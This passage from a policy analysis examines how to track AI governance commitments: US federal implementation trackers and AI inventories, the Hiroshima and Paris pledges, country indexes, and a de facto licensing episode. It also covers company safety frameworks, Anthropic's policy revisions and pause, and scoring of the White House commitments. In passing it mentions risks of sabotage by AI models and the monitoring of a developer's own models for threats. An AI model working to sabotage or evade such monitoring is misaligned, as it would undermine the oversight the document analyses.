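| Issue guidance on regulating AI | The White House budget office | August 2019 | A memorandum of November 2020 | Implemented |
| Publish a plan that follows the guidance | Agencies with regulatory powers, which nobody listed | May 2021 | Plans on agency websites | Not implemented |
| Pursue the order's strategic objectives | Agencies | None | None required | Not known |

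The researchers counted the memorandum as implemented even though it came out more than a year late, because they resolved doubts in the government's favour. For the same reason, they usually marked a task that required no public report as "not known" rather than as a failure.

| Law | Implemented | Not known | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| 2020 order | 2 | 12 | 2 |
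| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The researchers could therefore verify 27% of the tasks. (The main text of the paper gives 11 implemented tasks, and its summary table has two column headings swapped, but the line-by-line appendix adds up to 12.)

The 27% completion rate is a minimum. If agencies had completed all 26 unknown tasks, the rate would be 84%. The tracker can't narrow that range because an agency that did the work without announcing it looks the same as one that did nothing. The seven missed tasks are firmer evidence. They include a government-wide memorandum on buying and using AI, and a new job category that agencies needed to recruit AI specialists.

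All seven of the missed tasks had deadlines. Of the 19 tasks without a deadline, the researchers marked five as implemented and 14 as not known. An undated task is very hard to fail, so a government could improve its score by leaving out the dates. Comparing two governments' scores is therefore unfair unless the analyst separates dated tasks from undated ones.

The score also gives every task the same weight, although a memorandum that sets rules for all agencies matters more than a notice asking for comments. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledged this and published every row so that readers could apply their own weights.

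### Which agencies published their AI inventories

The 2020 order also told agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. The government had not made clear which agencies the order covered, so the researchers had to decide this to measure compliance. They started with 278 federal agencies and removed military, intelligence and independent regulatory agencies, which left 220. They then looked for each inventory in four places that a member of the public might try, including the web address that officials had suggested.

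Researchers found no inventory for 168 of the 220 agencies (76%). Some of the 168 may not have used AI at all, and the order didn't say whether such agencies had to file an empty list. Among the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees, 78 had none (62%). The strongest evidence comes from 49 agencies that a 2020 report had already identified as using AI, 23 of which had no inventory (47%).

The last figure is much stronger than the other two because there is independent evidence of who uses AI. The students who searched for New York City's hiring audits had no such evidence.

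The published inventories also had gaps. The housing department reported no AI uses, although the 2020 report had found some. Customs and Border Protection uses facial recognition to check travellers and runs a public website about it, but its parent department left the system out of its inventory. The Energy Department listed 45 uses from three offices but none from a fourth, which had boasted in 2020 of more than 60 AI projects.

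The plans for regulating AI had the same problem. Only five of 41 agencies had published one. The health department's plan identified 11 statutes that gave it authority over AI and listed four planned regulatory actions, while the Energy Department's plan had "None" in every section. A tracker that records only whether a plan exists would rate both departments the same.

Lawrence and colleagues blamed vague instructions, which left agencies to work out whether they were covered, and a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership. They didn't rule out other explanations. President Trump signed the 2020 order after losing the election, so officials may have expected his successor to drop it.

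The findings, released in December 2022, seem to have prompted eight agencies to post an inventory or an explanation. Lawrence and colleagues had warned that "checking these boxes is not the end itself", and a published score encourages agencies to post whatever document will count towards it. An analyst who repeats the exercise should therefore read some of the documents as well as count them.

### The 2023 order and its revocation

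President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was far broader than the earlier orders. The budget office followed it in 2024 with detailed instructions to agencies. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, examined whether agencies had appointed chief AI officers and issued plans for complying with the instructions. According to FedScoop, the paper was commissioned by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work.

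The new study improved on the old method by breaking the budget office's template for the plans into separate indicators and recording which ones each agency had answered, which makes a nearly empty plan easier to spot. It also used fixed lists of agencies and analysed budgets. Budgets are useful evidence because an agency can quickly appoint an existing official as chief AI officer, and a budget shows whether that official has any resources.

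The study came out in January 2025, the month in which Trump revoked the order.

A tracker with only three statuses can't properly record tasks from a revoked order. Suppose an order sets 100 tasks, and a new president revokes it after officials have completed 60. The score is 60% if the analyst keeps counting the unfinished tasks and 100% if the analyst drops them. Neither score shows that the government withdrew the other 40 tasks. The tracker needs a fourth status, "withdrawn", with a date. Analysts also need to recheck completed tasks, because a new administration can cancel guidance issued under the old one.

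The inventory requirement survived the revocation of Biden's order because it came from the 2020 order and Congress had also written it into the defence authorisation act for 2023. Digital Government Hub (2026) summarises a Brookings Institution study that counted more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. The study still described implementation as highly uneven.

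Rapid growth in an inventory can mean that agencies use more AI, that they report more of it, or both. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that independent audits had found substantial underreporting and inconsistent categories, so some of the growth probably comes from better reporting.

The inventories also change from year to year in ways that are hard to follow. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) compares the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases and finds that agencies rarely gave case-specific reasons for moving a use to a different category, or for the conditions under which a human is involved. When a use moves out of a category with strict safeguards, it may have become less dangerous, or the agency may have wanted fewer obligations. Comparing the releases entry by entry would reveal such moves.

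### The Hiroshima code

Tracking international promises is harder because no single government is responsible for them. The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and by the end of that year they had adopted a voluntary code of conduct that encourages developers of advanced AI to take 11 kinds of action, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly. In March 2024, G7 ministers promised to develop a way of monitoring the code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, designed a reporting framework for the G7 and launched it in February 2025.

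The governments promised a monitoring mechanism and set one up, so a task tracker would mark the promise as fully kept, even if the mechanism doesn't monitor anything.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first 24 reports. Each organisation answers up to 39 questions about itself, many of them about whether it does something rather than how. Most reports didn't clearly separate existing practices from planned ones, and few gave figures such as error rates. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models, so the answers are hard to compare. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework submitted a report.

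Bogen and colleagues still found the exercise valuable, partly because writing a report can make a company notice gaps in its own procedures. They also warned that stricter questions could discourage smaller companies. But a report that mixes current and planned practice is weak evidence that anyone follows the code, and its readers have few ways to check.

The OECD (2026) launched a second version on 28 May 2026, with a simpler structure and different questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete a report, including OpenAI, Microsoft and a preparatory school. Reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 will go into the OECD's next review. Each pledge names an organisation and a document, and the review sets a cutoff date, so anyone can compare the pledges with the published reports.

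### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The table sorts some of the Call's promises into a tracker's columns, using the text Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Promise | Who must act | Deadline | Possible proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models | Policymakers, researchers and developers together | None | A published framework |
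| Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, in a shared public repository | "We" | None | The repository |
| Build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Developers | None | Company records, mostly private |
| Offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Policymakers | None | A working channel in each country |
| Explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help | "We" | None | Any meeting on the subject |

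None of the promises in the table has a deadline, so signatories cannot miss one. The last promise is even weaker because the signatories only "recognize the value" of exploring the idea. The shared repository is the easiest promise to check. The shutdown mechanisms would matter most if they work, but the declaration does not require anyone to let outsiders test those mechanisms. Developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds a second qualifier, "as appropriate".

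In a much stricter-sounding sentence, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, with independent evaluation. But this binds a developer only as tightly as its national authority chooses, and leaves it nothing to comply with if the authority has no standards.

Even the list of signatories is uncertain. The Dutch government's page names nine countries, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, along with nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. Countries may have joined late, or one of the lists may be wrong. A tracker has to settle this first, because only signatories can break the promise. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

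Stanciuc also reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement. A month after the signing, it is too early to judge what the signatories have done in practice. An analyst can make up for the missing deadlines by announcing a check date now, such as 9 November 2027, and stating what would count as proof for each row. The signatories never agreed to that date, so a repository still missing then would not be a breach, but the analyst could report that a year had passed without one.

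### Country indexes

Tracking every promise by every government would take too many analysts, so country indexes ask a shorter list of questions, the same ones in every country. The largest such index on responsible AI is the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose second edition compares 135 countries. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, summarises that edition in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. It hired one local expert in each country to collect evidence up to September 2025.

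The second edition distinguishes more sharply than the first between having a framework on a topic (a law, policy, strategy or guideline) and showing evidence that the government has acted on it, for example by creating an oversight body, funding a programme or monitoring results. The experts found evidence of action in 55% of the cases where a framework was active.

Children's rights show why tracking should separate whether a framework exists from whether it is implemented. Of 135 countries, 55 (41%) have a framework that deals with AI and children's rights, but only 27 (20%) also show evidence of implementation. Counting frameworks alone would make protection look about twice as common as the evidence supports.

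For AI literacy, by contrast, more countries show some activity (106) than have a framework (71), so at least 35 are acting without one. Teaching people to use AI is popular and needs no law. In Africa, about 66% of frameworks on labour and skills show implementation, compared with about 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. Governments seem to act most readily on promises that place no burden on powerful groups, although the index doesn't test that explanation.

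The 55% has the same weakness as Stanford's 27%, because the experts can only record evidence they find. A government that publishes little will look inactive, so the index may partly measure how open governments are. Each country also has only one expert, which makes it hard to know whether a low score reflects the country's record or the expert's judgment. And evidence of action covers everything from a consultation to a working regulator, so a country can get credit for a consultation alone.

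### Licensing without a licensing law

All of these trackers start from a text and look for the actions it calls for, so they can miss actions it appears to rule out. The United States provided a clear example in June 2026.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models, and then design a framework for developers to volunteer unreleased models for assessment (Reddy, *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets that clause as ruling out a regulator that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

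Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The measure banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic's models returned on 1 July. While they were unavailable, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

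A careful coder would have correctly recorded that the order contains no licensing duty, and a line-by-line tracker would have been no more informative. Section 3(c) sets no task, so it would have no row. The row for the voluntary framework would read "not known" because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The tracker would suggest that little had happened while officials were deciding who could use the most capable models in the country.

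To catch this kind of gap, the analyst has to start from events, as with the lawsuits against OpenAI. The analyst would list every major model release since the order and check whether officials had delayed, narrowed or reversed each one, and if so, what legal power they had used.

"Licensing" is a debatable term for this arrangement. A licence is normally a permission that a company must obtain in advance, under published criteria. Anthropic's models were withdrawn after release, and OpenAI complied with a request. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the arrangement "arbitrary, post-hoc" and suggests that the administration may have been punishing Anthropic, which had tried to restrict the military's use of its models. That would make the withdrawal retaliation rather than policy, but it doesn't explain the request to OpenAI. Foundation for American Innovation's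 *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two cases together as proof of an involuntary preapproval system.

Two cases are a small sample, but a developer that has watched both will probably consult the government before its next release, regardless of what Section 3(c) provides. Because the framework is unpublished and the benchmark is classified, the public can't tell what the developer would have to show or check whether officials hold every company's models to the same standard.

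## What company safety frameworks bind a company to do

SB 53 makes the largest AI developers follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer's obligations under the law depend on what it has promised. California's Attorney General can enforce a commitment to withhold a model that fails a test, but has very little to enforce if the framework only requires the developer to "consider" withholding it.

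### Scoring the text

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after promising to do so at the Seoul summit. They did the work for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. Six other companies that made the same promise, including Mistral in France, had not published a framework.

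The researchers took 65 criteria from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (with security and safeguards, for example), and governance. Each area counts for a quarter of the total, though criteria within an area have different weights.

Each criterion has a checklist. The one for risk tolerance covers whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept in each domain, such as a number of deaths for biological risks. A framework that never mentions the matter gets 0%, a bare acknowledgement gets 10%, and a sketchy treatment gets 25%. The higher steps are 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary language such as "we may consider", which is partly why Google DeepMind ranked just below Meta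 here but above it in two other rankings.

One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. The study includes a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company can challenge any of them. But this procedure produces only agreed scores and no measure of inter-rater agreement, so Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI should count as a tie.

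The last column below is the simple average of the three areas other than governance, calculated from the published figures.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Average of the other three areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 16% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 17% |
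| xAI | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 13% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 8% |

The median score among the 12 companies was 18%. Nine scored zero on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, and the other three scored at most 10%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance that outsiders could verify. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

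Most frameworks used discretionary language about pausing, and some triggers depended on what competitors did. Meta's trigger applied only if its model would "uniquely" enable a dangerous scenario, so it would not be met if a rival's model could already do the same, however dangerous Meta's model was.

### The peer ceiling

The study also reports a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing text on every criterion. To compute it, the researchers took the highest of the 12 scores on each criterion and combined them using the usual weights.

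For example, G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, got 90% for its management risk committee and 25% for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic got 0% for the committee and 75% for the officer. If these two governance criteria were the whole test and counted equally, G42 would score 57.5% and Anthropic 37.5%. The peer ceiling, which averages the best score on each criterion, would be 82.5%. No company reaches it because none has both the committee and the officer.

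Stelling and colleagues argue that the ceiling shows what is feasible, since some company has already accepted each commitment in it. That is a good answer to a company that calls a particular clause impractical, but it is weaker evidence that all the commitments are feasible together. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score came from a company outside the five leading developers, and the researchers acknowledge that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they publish. Taking the highest of 12 judgements also tends to select those that are mistakenly generous, so 54% is probably a little too high.

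SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The researchers disclose this in footnotes. G42's score therefore partly measures agreement with SaferAI. This doesn't show favouritism, because people with a clear idea of a good framework will naturally help write one that fits it. G42 came third because of its governance score, and would have come fifth on the other three areas alone. Its score also sets the ceiling for the risk committee, where the next best was 25%. Because the scores are public, anyone can leave G42 out and recalculate the ceiling.

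The study measures what companies promise in writing, so a company that is careful in practice but promises little will score badly. It also checks whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company can earn points for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

### Tracking revisions

Companies rewrite their frameworks often, and a score describes only one version. To track the changes, an analyst compares two successive versions and marks each altered clause as stronger, weaker or clarifying. The analyst then looks for the company's stated reason and records the company's label for the change in a separate column, because the company may call a change a clarification when a reader would say it weakens the clause.

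Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new frameworks of two companies that revised theirs during the study. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also began to accept a small increase in risk relative to competitors as a justification for deployment. Neither company gave a clear reason for its changes, so it is hard to tell whether they were applying lessons learned or retreating from their commitments.

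Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic explained its reasons for the rewrite at length. The table shows the main changes, based on the new text and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI.

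| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied duty to pause if safeguards are inadequate, with an exception if competitors lack equivalent ones | Duty to delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Weaker |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry | Weaker |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required, with the same exception | Kept whatever competitors do | Stronger |
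| AI that automates AI research | Trigger when a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Trigger when a model can fit two years of progress into one | Weaker |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not listed | Weaker |
| Sabotage by AI models | No separate category | Separate category | Stronger |
| Reporting | Reports on particular models | Risk Reports every three to six months on all public models and some internal ones | Stronger |
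| Future safeguards | Broad standards for later capability levels, largely undefined | Public Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific, non-binding goals | Arguable |

The two scenarios in the first row are narrow. In one, Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Neither scenario covers a close race with even one careless company, so Anthropic would have no duty to delay in the situation where a company is under the most pressure to hurry.

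### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

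According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

That motive may soon have mattered. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the trigger for automated research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 removed the trigger. The test may have stopped working, as Anthropic implied, or it may have been about to become burdensome, and the timing fits both explanations. In the company's favour, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the trigger had not been met.

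Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later gave it a qualified defence. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could honour the commitment and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use the exception for careless competitors, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer more transparency. They preferred the third option, and thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway.

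They have many worries, though. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, while a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead will cause less alarm. Anthropic had let people believe that the commitment was firmer than it was, and some of them now trust its other promises less. Companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

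The defence depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic would not have kept its word. If that is right, the rewrite narrowed the gap between principle and practice by weakening the principle, without making anyone safer. An analyst who measured only the size of the gap would have recorded an improvement. The new reports are a gain, but they inform the public about a risk without limiting it.

### Five versions in five months

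Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes the revisions fairly easy to follow.

Some were plainly stronger. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company from outside its ordinary management, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

Other revisions loosened a rule in one respect and tightened it in another. In May, Anthropic rewrote its trigger for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old text covered models that could "significantly help" experts make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The new text requires a model that can substitute for scarce world-leading specialists, which raises the capability threshold. But the weapon now only has to be comparable to COVID-19, which lowers the harm threshold. A single rating of "stronger" or "weaker"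 would hide this, so the analyst should rate the two parts separately.

Anthropic's trigger for automated research shows why a company's own description of a revision needs checking. Readers of version 3.0 could take "two years of progress in one" to mean either that AI systems improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to meet because doubling productivity need not double progress. Anthropic says on its website that this did not significantly change the substance, but acknowledges "some substantive changes" in the changelog.

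In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. Two years of progress in one year would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

In July, Anthropic ruled out another case that could have met the trigger, in which AI tools double the speed of research compared with what it would otherwise have been, but progress stays level because other sources of improvement have slowed. Anthropic explained that the trigger is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, which a steady pace does not show. The reason is sensible, but an analyst should still record that two successive revisions excluded readings under which the trigger would have come sooner.

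Version 3.4 also narrowed Anthropic's promise to share unredacted Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. But the policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them are now in a position to do so. The same update requires Anthropic to disclose the existence of each redaction, which helps outsiders a little.

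It also helps to check whether a company changed a rule after missing it. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished some evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the short interval had forced rushed and poorer tests. That may well be true, and the delay was trivial, but a company that loosens each rule it misses will always be close to full compliance.

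### What happened when a trigger was met

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. Anthropic's policy allows a decision based on expectations because it covers acceleration that the company will "observe or expect". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already met the threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models at the time was low.

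Meeting the trigger commits Anthropic to do several things:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security;
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from its own staff and models;
- assess the alignment of its models systematically;
- make its internal testers better at defeating its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounties together;
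- report on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer.

The list does not include stopping. Anthropic had also finished part of the work before it declared the threshold met. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed its red-teaming goal for chemical and biological weapons on 6 October, nearly three months early.

The declaration exposed a drafting flaw. The duty to delay in the two competitor scenarios applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the threshold for automated research. But Anthropic can meet that threshold through the pace of progress across all its work, without any single model crossing it. Zinner reports that Anthropic, in its document on Claude Mythos 5.2 dated the day before the filing, said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. So the threshold had been met, but Anthropic's newest released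 model was apparently not "highly capable". No one could tell whether the duty to delay applied unless Anthropic said whether it expected such a model imminently.

Three weeks later Anthropic paused anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports a delay in training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) called the company's actions first steps that "we hope to formalize over time".

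Anthropic was now being more cautious than its policy required. Version 3.4 was still the current text when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. In that version, the company states only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover. A coder would have been right to mark this language as discretionary, and Anthropic used that discretion to pause. This is some evidence against the fear that dropping the commitment meant Anthropic would never pause. But the policy neither requires the pause to continue nor sets a condition for ending it, so Anthropic could resume releases without breaking a rule.

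EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company promised in its October roadmap to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI development by that date. Anyone can check whether the framework appears and whether it contains duties or only proposals.

### Two documents for one company

All of the changes above were to a voluntary policy. For SB 53, Anthropic has a separate document.

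When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. On 19 December, two weeks before the law took effect, the company instead published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it described as its answer to the law's requirement for a published framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025) quotes the company as saying that, under the law, commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

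Two months later, Anthropic openly abandoned its implied commitment to pause. But the change was to its voluntary policy, so the protection Anthropic had praised probably did not apply. According to a footnote in version 3.0, the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and Anthropic handles statutory definitions such as SB 53's in separate compliance documents.

The compliance document is the thinner of the two in some ways, and SaferAI's researchers scored the voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive. But the comparison has to be made risk by risk. The table does this for cyberattacks, drawing on the two policy texts, the duties that SB 53 attaches to a statutory framework, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

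| Question | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic list cyberattacks as a risk? | No | Yes |
| How much harm counts as catastrophic? | The most severe kinds, such as existential threats | SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage |
| What happens if Anthropic breaks it? | Damage to its reputation, and perhaps a claim under general law | SB 53's civil penalties |
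| How can Anthropic change it? | The board approves, and a changelog records the change | Anthropic publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |

Anthropic's statutory framework covers this risk and nuclear weapons, both of which its voluntary policy leaves out. This is probably because SB 53 names the two in its definition of catastrophic risk, so the statutory framework had to include them.

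The voluntary policy probably covers automated AI research more fully. SB 53's definition doesn't mention research automation, while the policy sets a detailed trigger and lists duties. Unless the compliance document repeats those duties, Anthropic could ignore them without breaching SB 53's requirement to follow its framework.

OpenAI also has two documents, its Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework is better known, but it is voluntary, and SB 53 makes the Frontier Governance Framework binding. This matters for California's claim that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring described in the Preparedness Framework. If the Frontier Governance Framework contains the same duty, a failure to monitor could violate SB 53. If only the Preparedness Framework contains it, the failure would be a broken public assurance, which consumer protection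 law covers well. That could be another reason the state's lawyers relied on older laws.

A reader can compare OpenAI's two documents by checking both for each clause that would matter for a dangerous hacking model. Stelling and colleagues describe three such clauses in the Preparedness Framework. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and it can act without the group and accept the remaining risk. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

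If the Governance Framework repeated the group's review but left out the board's power to reverse decisions, an analyst would mark the review as a legal duty and the reversal power as a voluntary promise. The analyst's table also needs a row for leadership's power to accept the remaining risk, because if the statutory framework includes that power, many decisions that the public might take for breaches would be lawful.

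### Finding the document that the law binds

Four checks help to identify a company's statutory framework:

1. Look for the document that the company itself presents as its framework under the law, usually in a compliance notice or a blog post from around the date the law took effect.
2. Read its definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion suggest a statutory document. Anthropic's footnote about "plain meaning" points the other way.
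3. Search for cross-references. If the statutory document requires the company to follow its voluntary policy, some or all of that policy may become binding too.
4. Save a dated copy, and compare it with the version in force on the day of any alleged breach.

SB 53 may bind a company to a safety policy that the company calls voluntary. The law defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a voluntary policy could fit that definition. California could then argue that a company with two such documents must follow both. It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed, because, as Stelling and colleagues note, it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

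Even a voluntary policy has some legal weight. SB 53 and consumer protection law restrict misleading public statements. Securities law penalises misleading statements to investors, and Anthropic has now described one of its thresholds in a prospectus. These laws punish a company for deceiving people about its policy, but they don't stop it from openly changing the policy.

### The case for flexible, self-written rules

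The companies can reasonably argue that they should write their own rules and keep them loose because precise rules about AI go out of date quickly. Anthropic's first policy fixed how much computing power its testers should use and how large a safety margin they should establish. A year later the company dropped both figures because it expected such methods to become obsolete, and because testers could not yet measure the margin with any confidence. A legislature that had put those numbers in a statute would have needed a new bill to remove them.

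Fixed rules can also make companies promise less. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its framework but does much less about one that writes a modest framework and keeps to it. Since a company might be fined for each broken promise, it has a reason to make few promises in its statutory document. A separate voluntary policy lets it set more ambitious goals, some of which may later become standard practice and then law. The "trust but verify" defence of SB 53 relies on similar reasoning.

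The argument for discretion works better for some parts of a framework than for others. Nobody yet has a settled method for estimating how likely a model is to help with a biological attack, and even the peer ceiling on risk analysis is only 39%, so discretion is understandable there. Banks and nuclear operators, however, have had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors for decades, and the median governance score is still only 20%, against a peer ceiling of 75%. Internal audit doesn't become obsolete when a new model arrives, yet seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for it.

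## Scoring companies on what they publish

A company's safety framework contains its promises, but the evidence that it keeps them is scattered across blog posts, technical reports, bug-bounty rules and system cards (reports published with new models that describe their capabilities, tests and safeguards). Several groups collect this material and score companies on it. The totals depend heavily on how the scorers treat promises that don't apply to a company and promises it has published nothing about.

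### Thirty questions about eight promises

The White House commitments of 2023 did not specify what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment, each tied to a verbatim excerpt. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company got a 1 if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the excerpt describes, and a 0 otherwise.

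The researchers began with each company's main documents. They then used a script to search Perplexity, an AI search service, for anything the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and read the pages it linked to. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Two of them independently scored all 480 items, with a source and a quotation for each, and agreed on about three-quarters. The whole team settled the rest.

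The vaguer phrases needed extra criteria. To pass on "empowering trust and safety teams", a company had to identify such a team and publish evidence that it had enough resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection AI passed. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them.

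| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 17% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The mean score was about 53%.

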